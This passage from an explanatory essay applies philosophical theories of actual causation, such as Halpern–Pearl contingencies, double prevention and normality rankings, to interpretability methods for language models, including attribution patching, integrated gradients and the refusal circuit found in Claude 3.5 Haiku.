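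Edin and colleagues found the redundant pattern in every input they tested. The average count per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets, and it depends on their thresholds for similarity and importance. Their method, GIM, evens out the attention weights during the backward pass, which approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. They acknowledge that this effect is the right one to measure only if the change under study would affect all those scores.

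### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A gradient estimate can also fail without any flat region. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of −2.7, for a total of 0.3. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, making it −2.97, the estimated total is 0.03, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* handles this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer is equivalent to holding its output at its original value, so each pass is a small-change version of the Halpern–Pearl test with one layer as the contingency. In the preemption network, P has a direct effect of 3 and an effect of −3 through Q, so blocking Q's layer leaves only the direct effect.

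Kramár and colleagues checked the three neurons in Pythia-12B that this correction helped most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna and colleagues apply path averaging to the edges between components. Plain edge attribution multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Their method, EAP-IG, instead averages that gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens).

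On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the averaged scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching, always higher than the plain scores. But their total error was not consistently smaller, and they matched exact patching's ranking of edges better only among roughly the top 50. Averaging helped most on verb agreement, where circuits from plain edge attribution failed completely with fewer than 1,000 edges. On the IOI task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's margin, while those from exact patching quickly passed 80%.

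### How closely newer estimates match patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces gradients with coefficients that treat attention weights and normalization as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, this raised the correlation with patching from 0.006 to 0.956. But like attribution graphs, the method leaves out any effect a component has by redirecting attention.

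Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature of the margin. They measure the error on the five most important components as a share of the range of true effects. On the IOI task, correcting the estimate in five steps reduced this error from 15–20% to 3–7% in four of five models. On factual recall, it fell only from 42–69% to 32–64%.

The steps matter because a perfectly flat point has zero curvature as well as zero gradient. For the saturated input at x = 2, a one-step correction adds nothing, while five steps toward 0 recover 0.8 of the true change of 1.

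Other studies also find that attribution patching agrees unevenly with full patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.946 between the two methods in one robot-control model and 0.089 in another. Layer normalization doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that agreement didn't improve after removing it from GPT-2.

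Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a sample of exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. This cut the error by 75% to 79% for average effects over many factual prompts. For single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, it cut the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact patches of the components that looked most important. A researcher explaining one output should therefore still patch the components that look most important directly.

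Patching one component at a time misses redundant causes, so close agreement with it isn't always the right goal. Edin and colleagues report scores from a benchmark that rewards circuits for retaining the model's performance. On the IOI task in GPT-2, exact patching of each edge scored 2.30, GIM 2.24, EAP-IG 1.85 and plain edge attribution 1.20. In a small Qwen model, exact patching scored only 1.21, behind EAP-IG at 1.63 and GIM at 2.02. However, Zhang and Wang found that GIM matched the results of single-head patching less accurately than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, so it can score well on the benchmark and still match single-head patching poorly.

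### What the path has to pass through

Averaging gradients along a path recovers a cause hidden by saturation only if the path leaves the flat region. If a single input is saturated, moving that input is enough, but if two inputs overdetermine the output, the path has to lower both. If we move x1 from 1 to 0 while x2 stays at 1, y never changes and the average gradient is 0. With small enough steps, integrating along one component's own path gives the same result as patching that component, so it also misses redundancy. EAP-IG can credit redundant components because blending the prompts changes them together.

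Integrated gradients still can't detect a silent backup. Suppose that P and the signal B in the preemption network rise in step as we move from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. When P writes 3α, B is α, so Q writes max(0, 3α − 3α) = 0 at every point. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the change in Q's output between the two prompts, which is 0, so Q's score is 0 however steep the gradient. Real backups are rarely completely silent, but Gong and colleagues found that EAP-IG ranked the known IOI backups only slightly better than chance.

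A path that activates Q partway also fails to reveal the backup. If we remove P first and then turn B off, Q rises from 0 to 3 and falls back to 0, so its contributions along the path cancel. We need a baseline in which the backup is active, so we remove P and leave B on, and Q writes 3. Compared with that baseline, P's direct contribution in the original run is 3 higher and Q's is 3 lower. The two differences explain why the sum is unchanged, and Q's difference reveals the backup.

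## Can silence and inhibition be causes?

In the preemption network, the silence of the backup Q contributed nothing to the answer. Other silent components matter more, because the model would have answered differently if they had been active. Whatever kept such a component silent helped to bring about the answer by what philosophers call double prevention, which means preventing something that would have prevented the answer.

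In Hall's example, Suzy and Billy are now pilots in a war. Suzy is flying to bomb a target, with Billy as her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy fighter hundreds of miles from her, and she completes her mission without learning of it. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy pilot would have shot her down, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot.

Hall argues that the shot nevertheless didn't produce the bombing, because the link between them fails all three principles of production. Locality fails because no continuous chain of events runs from Billy's gun to Suzy's plane. Intrinsicness fails because Billy's shot would have made no difference if the enemy's base had been planning to call its pilot home, even though he and Suzy would have done exactly the same things. Transitivity fails because the enemy pilot was in the air only because an alarm clock had gone off that morning. The shot depended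 on the alarm and the bombing depended on the shot, but it would be absurd to say that the alarm helped destroy the target. Hall concludes that double prevention involves dependence but not production.

Jonathan Schaffer replies that double prevention is too common to treat as a lesser kind of causation. In many guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring. A nerve makes a muscle contract by causing the release of calcium, which moves a protein that was blocking the sites where the muscle's filaments grip each other. Biologists call this disinhibition. Hall counts dependence as one kind of causation, so he can still say that pulling the trigger causes the shot in that sense. But his view implies that pulling a trigger may do nothing to produce the shot, which is hard to accept. In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) takes a middle position, holding that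 the well-known theoretical arguments count only against one variety, "blocking" double prevention.

### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

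Their attribution graphs suggest that the apology is the default. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. "Unknown name" features add to this input. Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit both groups. The "can't answer" features are therefore silent or weak when the model answers "Basketball", unlike copy-suppression heads, which actively push against an answer.

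Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model.

| Question | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Activate "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" features | Not enough for a refusal |
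| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Activate "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually a refusal |

The Karpathy case is the most useful for explaining a single output because the model made the mistake without any intervention. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the features that Jordan's name activates. These features apparently suppressed the apology, even though the model couldn't name one of Karpathy's papers correctly.

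The third intervention did not cause a refusal, though it should have if the account were complete. Most of the other interventions needed changes much larger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### The verdicts on a small version

A network with four variables reproduces the main results. D is the default signal from the conversation format, K is a known-entity feature, and A is the pathway that promotes the name of a sport. The "can't answer" feature is C = max(0, D − K). The model names a sport if A is greater than C, and otherwise apologises.

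| Case | D | K | C | A | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Sport |
| Batkin | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Apology |
| Weakly familiar name | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Sport |
| Batkin, without the conversation format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Sport |

The last row also has a counterpart in Claude. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

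In the Jordan case, removing K raises C to 3, which gives an apology, so K is a but-for cause of the sport. A is also a but-for cause, because without it the two sides are tied at 0. So is C's silence, if we allow 3 as its alternative value. A but-for cause is a cause under every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, so K = 4, C = 0 and A = 2 are all causes. D = 3 is not, because lowering it leaves C at 0.

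Head P in the preemption network had a direct effect but no total effect. K is the reverse if we take A − C as the margin here, since removing it has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 3. Freezing later components therefore reveals that P is a cause but not that K is.

Accounts based on production disagree about this case. A = 2 and C = 0 together guarantee a sport, and neither does so alone, so both are NESS causes. K is also a NESS cause, because K = 4 guarantees C = 0. On Hall's account, only A produces the sport, because an absence can't be part of a productive process. His point about intrinsicness also applies, because K's importance comes from a threat outside the path from A to the answer. Without the conversation format, K, C and A can keep the same values as in the Jordan case, but removing K no longer changes anything.

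However, it's less clear in a network than in a war what counts as an absence. An enemy pilot who never arrives is absent however we describe the battle, but whether a feature is zero depends partly on how we write the equations. Suppose we replace C with a "can answer" feature equal to 3 − C, and say the model names a sport if this feature and A add up to more than 3. The responses are the same in every case, but for Jordan the new feature is 3, and K seems to produce the sport by activating it. This is a reason not to deny K a causal role just because it acts through a zero.

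### Why silent features get no credit

Methods that multiply a feature's activation by a gradient give a silent feature a score of 0, as they do the backup Q. In the Jordan case, C's score is 0 × (−1) = 0. K is active but also scores 0, because it has pushed C's input to −1, where a small change in K leaves C at 0, so K's gradient is 0. A gets all the credit, though it has the same value when the model apologises to someone asking about Batkin.

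Comparing the two prompts corrects this. C changes from 0 to 3 between them, so attribution patching correctly predicts that restoring its Batkin value would lower the margin by exactly 3. Scoring K requires integrated gradients because of the flat region. As K rises from 0 to 4 with D held at 3, the gradient is 1 until K reaches 3 and 0 afterwards, so K's score is 4 × 3/4 = 3. A baseline with every variable at 0 would fail again because D and K would rise together, C would stay at 0 along the whole path, and K's score would be 0.

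Attribution graphs have the same limitation. By default they include only active features, and *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making them, computes effects only for features with non-zero values. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a response may depend crucially on a feature's silence. Researchers can add a silent feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, but they have to pick it out of the 30 million features in Claude's substitute model. Researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts and looking at features active on at least one of them.

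Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding suppressed features without a second prompt by looking for silent features that a single ablation would activate. This works in the small network, where removing K activates C. But suppose two known-entity features, K1 and K2, each write 4, and C = max(0, 3 − K1 − K2). Removing either one leaves C at 0, so the search misses C. Several features inhibit the "can't answer" group in Claude, so this kind of redundancy is a realistic concern.

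About 99% of features are silent on any given prompt. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) propose separating suppressed features from idle ones by measuring how strongly the input drives each feature and how strongly active features inhibit it.

Image classifiers can also rely on what is missing from a picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the image would lower the neuron's activation. For example, a network may classify a dog as an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks a spaniel's snout. Standard attribution methods can't show this, because they assign scores only to what is in the picture. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where a spaniel's snout should get a negative score.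 They also search for the images that activate a neuron least, since these show what inhibits it.

They tested both methods on a small network they had built by hand to detect motion. One of its outputs adds evidence of movement to the right and subtracts evidence of movement to the left. Standard methods showed only the addition, while the new ones also showed the subtraction. The researchers caution that a negative score may be noise and doesn't prove inhibition by itself. The scores also come from other pictures, so they show what the network is generally sensitive to. To check whether a missing snout mattered to one classification, someone would still have to add a snout to that picture.

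Inhibition can occur without a negative connection. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes features that can weaken when a distracting word, "twitter" in one example, draws attention away from the word that activates them. Adding more copies of a distracting word weakened the features further, so their activity partly depends on that word being absent. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns would miss this dependence even if it included every silent feature.

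*DifFRACT* (2026) also reports active suppression in image generators. It reports that changing one depicted concept into another requires intervening on both the features that are present and those that suppress the alternative.

### Too many absences

Once we count silence as a cause, it is hard to say which other absences to exclude. Hall points out that if dependence is enough for causation, the causes of his typing include a meteorite not hitting his house and the President not walking in to interrupt him. Anyone who thinks causation takes more than dependence has to say what else makes an absence a cause.

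The same thing happens in the small network if we add a feature E that is active on medical questions and promotes an apology. The model now names a sport only if A is greater than C + E. E is 0 for Jordan, but forcing it to 3 would give an apology, so E = 0 passes the but-for test just as C = 0 does. A language model has millions of silent features, and any that could block the answer would pass too.

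One response is to accept them all as causes. Hall notes that a complete list of a fire's causes includes the oxygen in the air, though we would normally mention only the lightning. E's silence could likewise be a cause that nobody has reason to mention. This view is consistent, but we still have to choose which causes to report in an explanation, and the same problem arises there.

Another option is to deny that absences are causes at all. This removes E, but it also removes C, and with it the link between K and the answer. Only A is left, and A = 2 in both the Jordan and Batkin cases, so A alone can't explain why the model answered one question and apologised for the other.

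More selective answers keep some absences and drop the rest:

- Count a silence only if the feature would have been active on a chosen contrasting prompt.
- Count it only if something in the prompt was driving the feature and something else suppressed it.
- Count it only if the silence was abnormal.

All of these keep C and exclude E in the Jordan case. C is active for Batkin, and its normal state in this circuit is on. D drives it and K suppresses it. E is silent for both names, and nothing drives it.

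The three rules give different explanations of why the model apologised when asked about Batkin. K was silent, and setting it to 4 would have led the model to name a sport. The contrast rule counts K's silence as a cause because K is active for Jordan. The other two rules don't, because nothing was driving or suppressing K, and a feature for a famous person is normally silent. The contrast rule seems right here, because the obvious explanation of the apology is that the name was unfamiliar.

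The contrast rule makes the list of causes depend on the comparison. E's silence would also count as a cause if the contrast were a medical question. Activation patching already depends on a second prompt, so researchers following the rule only have to state which prompt they used. The suppression rule is still useful for finding candidate causes when nobody knows which contrast to try.

### When dependence does not carry through

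Hall's alarm clock also shows that we can't establish a cause just by joining dependences into a chain. The boulder that rolls toward a hiker, another of his examples, makes the reason easier to see. Let each variable be 1 if the event happens:

- Duck = Boulder
- Survive = 1 if Boulder = 0 or Duck = 1, and otherwise 0

The hiker dies if we set Duck to 0 while the boulder is rolling. If we set Boulder to 0, the hiker doesn't duck either, but survives because there is no longer any danger.

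Part of Claude's refusal circuit seems to work in the same way. A name activates the "unknown name" features by default, but a famous name also activates known-entity features, which suppress the "unknown name" features. Their silence then depends on the known-entity features, which depend on the name. But if the prompt contained no name, the "unknown name" features would still be silent, because nothing would have activated them.

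Mueller expects such failures to be common in neural networks. He cites a condition from Halpern under which dependence is guaranteed to carry from A through B to C. A must be able to bring about every value of B, and B must lie on every path from A to C. One neuron rarely controls another completely, and there are usually many paths around any given neuron.

A bottleneck that everything has to pass through guarantees transitivity only if the first variable in the chain can bring about every state of the bottleneck. Mueller suggests that chains would be reliable if B were the entire residual stream, which is such a bottleneck, but this isn't enough. In the preemption network, the pair of outputs (P, Q) is also a bottleneck, yet the answer doesn't depend on P, because no value of P can set both outputs to 0.

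If dependence isn't transitive, a search that keeps only components that change the output can miss what activated those components. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, which predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. An earlier study had traced this prediction to features that copy patterns from the list and a more general succession feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence. The succession feature had no inputs in the circuit that study found, so the circuit didn't explain what activated it.

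Mueller repeated the search, using the activation of the succession feature instead of the score for the next word. This time the search found earlier stages. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the second detect sequences of numbers in any order, and those in the third detect increasing sequences. In a parallel route, features for commas lead to features for commas in lists of numbers. These inputs also showed that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, which was not clear from its effect on the output.

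The case study doesn't show that the earlier features had no effect on the output. Their effects may have cancelled, as the boulder's do, or they may have fallen below the search's cutoff. To find out, one would have to measure each feature's total effect on the prediction without a cutoff. Either way, requiring an effect on the output hid how the model had built the succession feature.

Including every local dependence would create the opposite problem by letting in incidental ones. Mueller's search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than the way the model counts. He recommends keeping some local dependencies, using more varied texts to filter out incidental ones, and reading each connection as a claim only about the two components it joins. A number detector can then help explain why the succession feature was active, but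 a researcher would have to test its effect on the "4" before calling it a cause of that output.

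## Does the contingency test admit too many causes?

Halpern and Pearl's test identifies causes that a backup would otherwise hide, but critics object that it also counts non-causes as causes. Fischer names the philosophers Ned Hall, Jonathan Livengood and Brad Weslake among those who find the older versions of the test too permissive. Halpern responds to examples from these three, and from Wolfgang Spohn and Clark Glymour and colleagues, by building more detailed causal models. Hall also proposed a replacement theory in 2007, and Hitchcock (2009) gave counterexamples to it in *Structural Equations and Causation*.

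Fischer discusses an example that counts against every version of the test. A flips a switch left or right. B wants light, so B sees A's choice and sets a second switch to match. The bulb turns on because both switches point the same way. If we hold B's switch where it was and flip A's, the bulb stays dark, so A's choice qualifies as a cause under the test. But A had no control over whether the bulb came on, because B would have copied either choice. Fischer reports that Halpern shares the intuition that A's choice was not a cause. A transformer could contain the same arrangement if an early head stored a name in one of two directions in the residual stream and a later head read from whichever direction the early head had used.

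The objection gets stronger as the number of variables grows. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe a robot pushing a block across a table in a room full of other objects. Every object counts as a cause of the block's moving, however far away it is, because it could have been in the block's way. Chuck and colleagues accept that these verdicts are technically correct, but a list of causes is useless if everything is always a cause.

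### The weakest of four heads

Halpern's 2015 version can produce a similar result even when every alternative value is 0. Suppose four heads write 5, 3, 2 and 0.5, no head reads another's output, and the answer is "Mary" if the sum exceeds 5.

| Heads removed | Remaining sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | Mary |
| 5 | 5.5 | Mary |
| 3 and 2 | 5.5 | Mary |
| 5 and 3 | 2.5 | John |
| 5 and 2 | 3.5 | John |
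| 5 and 0.5 | 5 | John |
| 3, 2 and 0.5 | 5 | John |

No single head is a but-for cause. The last four rows list the minimal causes, and the weakest head belongs to two of them, although it supplied less than 5% of the sum. Removing it together with the strongest head changes the answer, but removing either alone does not.

A defender can reply that this verdict is correct if the outcome is the word. When the strongest head is working, any one of the other three is enough to complete "Mary". When it isn't, all three are required. The head that writes 0.5 therefore matters to the word in exactly the same way as the head that writes 3. The verdict seems wrong because we are thinking of the margin, to which the two heads contribute very different amounts.

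But a small change in the threshold reverses this verdict. If we lower the threshold from 5 to 4.9, removing the heads that write 5 and 0.5 leaves a sum of 5, which is now enough for "Mary". The weakest head is then not part of any cause, even though every head writes the same value as before.

We can state the general condition exactly. Let r be the amount we have to remove to change the answer, which is 5.5 in the original example. A head that writes a positive amount x is part of a cause if and only if some group G of the other supporting heads satisfies

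r − x ≤ total written by G < r

Removing G alone then doesn't change the answer, but removing our head as well does. We can drop any members of G that aren't needed, but we can't drop our head, because removing any part of G without it leaves the answer unchanged. Conversely, if a head belongs to a minimal cause, the rest of that cause is a group like G. Heads that write against "Mary" never belong to a minimal cause, because removing them only helps "Mary".

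With many heads, some group's total will almost always fall just short of the threshold. Twenty supporting heads form about a million groups. If the heads write 10 logits between them, the groups' totals are on average about a hundred-thousandth of a logit apart, so adding a head that writes only a hundredth of a logit will usually bring some group up to the threshold. The totals cluster near the middle of the range, so exceptions are more likely when the answer wins narrowly. For example, with a threshold of 9 in the four-head example, the three larger heads are each but-for causes and the weakest is not part of any cause.

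Exceptions also occur when heads write equal amounts. In the vote network, eleven heads each write 1, and a sum of 6 is enough for "Mary". Suppose a twelfth head writes 0.5. Removing it along with five of the others leaves exactly 6, so the answer is still "Mary". Removing six of the others changes the answer even if the new head stays, so the new head is not part of a cause. But if six of the eleven heads write 1.05 and the other five write 0.95, removing five of the stronger heads leaves 6.3, and removing the new head too leaves 5.8, which gives "John". A 5% variation is enough to make the new head part of a cause, and the heads of a trained model vary by much more than that.

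In a real model, later heads also take input from earlier ones, so this arithmetic is exact only for the heads' direct contributions, with later components frozen. Even so, the 2015 version seems likely to count nearly every head that pushed toward the answer as part of some cause.

### Contingencies with values that never occurred

The 2001 and 2005 versions are permissive for a different reason. They allow us to set other variables to values they didn't have, so the heads' actual values don't need to add up to a suitable total. With the threshold at 4.9, we can set the strongest head to 0 and turn the head that writes 3 down to 2.5. The sum is then 5 with the weakest head and 4.5 without it, so the weakest head is a cause. We can make any positive contributor decisive, however small, by turning other heads down to the right level.

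In the 2015 version, turning heads partway down doesn't make the weakest head part of a cause. We may change the members of a candidate cause to any allowed values, but the minimality condition rules out the candidate if setting only some of its members to 0 would have changed the answer. At a threshold of 4.9, the weakest head can make a difference only if we also change the strongest head and at least one of the heads that write 3 and 2. Setting the strongest head and either of those two to 0 changes the answer without any change to the weakest.

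The 2015 version also excludes the losing candidate's voters in a three-way election, whom the older versions count as causes of the winner's victory. Critics who object to counting those voters have a reason to prefer it, but excluding the weakest of the four heads would require some further limit on what counts as a cause.

### The cost of finding the causes

Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left free to respond, so n variables allow 3ⁿ combinations. That is about 2.3 × 10¹³ for the 28 variables that Strobel and colleagues could handle, and about 5 × 10⁶⁸ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

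Computer scientists describe the worst case with complexity classes. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a single head is a cause under the 2015 version is in NP. The evidence is a replacement value for the head and a list of components to freeze, and a computer can check it by running the network once.

For a group of heads, we also have to show that no smaller group would do, and there is no comparable shortcut for showing that something doesn't exist. Problems that combine a claim that something exists with a claim that something doesn't form the class D₁ᴾ. The older versions are harder because their safeguard requires a contingency under which the outcome still occurs for every way of restoring other variables. Claims of the form "there is a contingency such that, for every restoration, ..." lead to the class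 Σ₂ᴾ. Problems in D₂ᴾ combine a claim of that form with the denial of another.

| Version | Is this set of variables a cause? | Easier cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete if every variable has two values |
| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete for a single variable |
| 2015 | D₁ᴾ-complete | NP-complete for a single variable |

"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the 2001 results, *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* proved those for 2005, and Halpern those for 2015. Deciding whether a head is *part* of a cause under the 2015 version means finding a suitable group and checking that it is minimal, so the problem is at most as hard as the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ.

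These are worst cases, and finding causes can be much easier in a network with a simple structure. If the heads' contributions add up, only the totals matter. We can round each contribution to a thousandth of a logit and work through the heads one at a time, recording which totals are reachable. For 143 other heads and totals of up to 10 logits, this takes about 1.4 million steps. Apart from rounding errors, we can then tell whether a given head is part of any cause, although listing all the causes could still take exponentially long.

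Lee and Bareinboim prove that their definition can be checked in polynomial time if the number of direct inputs per variable and the length of causal paths are bounded. The other definitions they tested, including the 2015 version, exceeded a ten-second limit on random models with more than about 12 variables. But the time needed to check Lee and Bareinboim's definition still grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the path length, so the guarantee helps little with a late head in GPT-2 small, which has well over a hundred direct inputs.

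### Approximate searches

Newer methods save time by searching without a guarantee that they will find every cause. Strobel and colleagues compared their exact algorithm with a heuristic search that Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles published in 2025. The heuristic was the fastest method on models with up to 10 variables, but most of its runs exceeded the three-minute limit at 14 variables and all of them did at 16. It can also miss causes or return sets that aren't minimal. A 2026 method from Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, which follows gradients, is also incomplete. When Strobel and colleagues limited their own search to causes with at most eight members, it finished almost every test with up to 38 variables and solved some with 56, but it can't find larger causes.

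Urbaniak and colleagues use random sampling to estimate their graded score, a weighted average over choices of which variables to hold fixed. In their benchmark, when holding a set of variables fixed revealed a dependence, adding more variables to the set never hid it, so sampling only small sets reduced accuracy only slightly. They don't assume this holds for other models, and in the worst case finding a rare dependence by sampling takes as much computation as trying every set.

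The weighting also bears on the objection. In their example, someone drops a lit match near a petrol station and a fire follows. In one version the person is standing beside the pump. In the other the person is 200 feet away, and the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump. Some contingency makes dropping the match a cause in both versions, but a weighting that gives little weight to freak circumstances lowers its score in the second. However, Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a variable's score is above zero exactly when it is a cause in Halpern's sense, so we would still have to choose a cut-off to shorten the list of causes.

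### Ranking possibilities by how normal they are

Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed allowing only reasonably normal contingencies. They start with a partial ranking of possible worlds by normality, where a world assigns a value to every variable in the model. If an outcome depends on a cause under some contingency, the world where that contingency holds and the cause is changed is called a witness world. Under their strict rule, something counts as a cause only if it has a witness world at least as normal as the actual world. A milder rule keeps all the causes but grades each one by its most normal witness world. According to Halpern, people in experiments seem to judge causes this way.

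Either rule deals with a standard problem case, in which someone neglects their flowers and the flowers die. The Queen of England could also have watered them, but a world where she does is so strange that we don't call her failure to do so a cause. Fischer mentions a simpler way to get the same result, which is to leave out of the model anything that isn't a serious possibility.

For a network, the obvious measure of normality is how often a combination of activations occurs. By that measure, the strict rule excludes P from the causes of "Mary" in the preemption network, even though the contingency test was meant to count P as a cause. P's witness world under the 2015 version has P at 0, the signal B at 1 and the backup Q at 0, and the network never produces that combination. The 2005 version can avoid the exclusion by turning off both P and B, which gives the ordinary state found on a prompt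 with three unrelated names. But this sets B to a value it didn't actually have, and critics of the older versions object to allowing that.

Someone also has to supply the ranking. Chuck and colleagues object that nobody can write one by hand for a large system with continuous values, and that earlier work gives no guidance on learning one. Even if each attention head in GPT-2 small could only be on or off, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³ worlds to rank.

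### Functional actual causes

Chuck and colleagues replace the ranking with regions in which some variables make no difference. In their simplest example, a pusher, a block and an obstacle are on a line from 0 to 100. The pusher starts at 49 and moves two units to the right, pushing the block from 50 to 52. The obstacle is behind them at 20. It could have stopped the block from in front, so the usual definitions count its position as a cause.

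Their definition divides all possible states into regions and labels each region with a set of variables. Within a region, the outcome depends only on the variables in its label. A functional actual cause must meet conditions like Halpern's, and the actual state must also lie in the region labelled with that cause. The obstacle matters only when it is close enough in front of the block. The actual state lies in a region where only the pusher's position matters, so only the pusher is a cause.

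To keep the labels short, they choose the regions that minimise

Σₖ (size of region k) × (number of variables in its label)

Their algorithm learns the regions from observations. In simulated environments, including a small version of the video game Breakout and a robot pushing objects, it identified causes much more accurately than rules of thumb such as physical closeness.

This removes remote obstacles but helps less with weak contributors. If the outcome is the margin and the heads' contributions add, every head makes a difference in every state. So there is only one region, labelled with all the heads, and under the definition they are all one joint cause.

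If the outcome is the word, we can draw the regions in more than one way. The four heads have 16 on-off settings. A region labelled with the strongest head alone can hold 14 of them, and one labelled with the weakest head alone can hold 10. Both regions can include the actual run. In each case, a second region labelled with one other head can hold the remaining settings. Each setting then needs just one variable, so the two divisions get the same score under the formula, though one makes the strongest head the cause and the other makes the weakest head the cause.

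Chuck and colleagues also suggest, as future work, counting a variable only if changing it would alter the outcome in at least a chosen percentage of states. Removing the strongest of the four heads changes the answer in six of the eight settings of the other heads, while removing any of the other three changes it in two of eight. A 30% cut-off would therefore exclude the weakest head, but also the heads that write 3 and 2.

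### Cut-offs and stricter minimality

A cut-off based on degree of responsibility doesn't separate the four heads, because each belongs to a cause with two members and so has a degree of 1/2. A weak head gets a high degree whenever removing one strong head brings the answer close to changing. In the vote network, a cut-off of 1/5 would exclude all eleven heads, which have a degree of 1/6, and leave the answer with no causes.

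Shapley values for the word do a little better, giving 1/2 to the strongest head and 1/6 to each of the others, but they don't distinguish a head that wrote 0.5 from one that wrote 3. A cut-off on how much each head wrote would separate the two and needs only one run. However, choosing a cut-off means judging which causes are worth mentioning, not testing for causation. It would also miss heads that act through other heads.

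We might instead tighten the minimality condition. Lee and Bareinboim require the candidate and the variables in its contingency to be minimal together, so that no smaller part of the combined set could change the outcome. For example, the 2001 version counts the man who loaded the unused gun as a cause of the prisoner's death. The tighter condition rules him out, because changing only the real killer's action, which is part of the contingency, would have saved the prisoner.

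The weakest head passes this stricter test if each head can only be on or off. If we turn off the strongest head as the contingency, removing the weakest changes the answer, although neither change is enough alone. The weakest head also meets their other conditions, so it counts as a cause by itself instead of as part of a joint cause.

Counting only the causes with the fewest members also fails, because the strongest and weakest heads form a cause with just two. Requiring the smallest possible removal is worse. Changing the answer requires removing at least 5.5, and the only two of the four causes that remove exactly that much both contain the weakest head.

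### Naturally occurring activations

Another option is to allow only combinations of activations that the network produces on real prompts. This would address the worry that freezing components creates impossible states, but it has the same drawback as ranking by frequency, because it excludes P's witness world in the preemption network.

Elsewhere, the causes that the rule removes depend on which heads tend to be active together. Suppose the strongest and weakest of the four heads respond to the same signal, so they are always on or off together, while the other two stay on. Then the only natural way to silence the strongest head is to silence the weakest too. Of the four minimal causes, the rule would keep only the one consisting of these two heads, so it would keep the weakest head but exclude the head that writes 3.

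Activations are also continuous, so an exact combination of 144 outputs will hardly ever occur twice. Researchers would have to accept combinations close enough to observed ones, and the verdict on one output would depend on how much distance they allow and which prompts they have collected.

### Coarser variables

Merging components reduces the number of possible causes and the computation needed to find them. If we treat each layer of GPT-2 small as one variable, there are 3¹² or 531,441 combinations, few enough to test on a single prompt. A weak head is then no longer listed as a cause, because it is only part of its layer.

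But merging can also hide the largest contributor. Suppose the head that writes 5 is in one layer and the other three heads, which write 5.5 in total, are in a second layer. Removing the second layer leaves 5 and changes the answer, while removing the first leaves 5.5 and doesn't. The second layer is therefore a but-for cause, and the first isn't part of any cause, even though it contains the strongest head.

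We can limit this problem by starting with coarse variables and dividing them where necessary. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, do this for systems with random behaviour, such as a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot. Their method searches a simplified model, and any cause it finds there is also a cause in the full model. If it finds none, it adds detail to the model and searches again. This improved efficiency by up to 95%. They did not test it on the inside of a neural network. For the four heads, it would also stop too early, because it would find a cause in the two-layer model and not divide the layers further.

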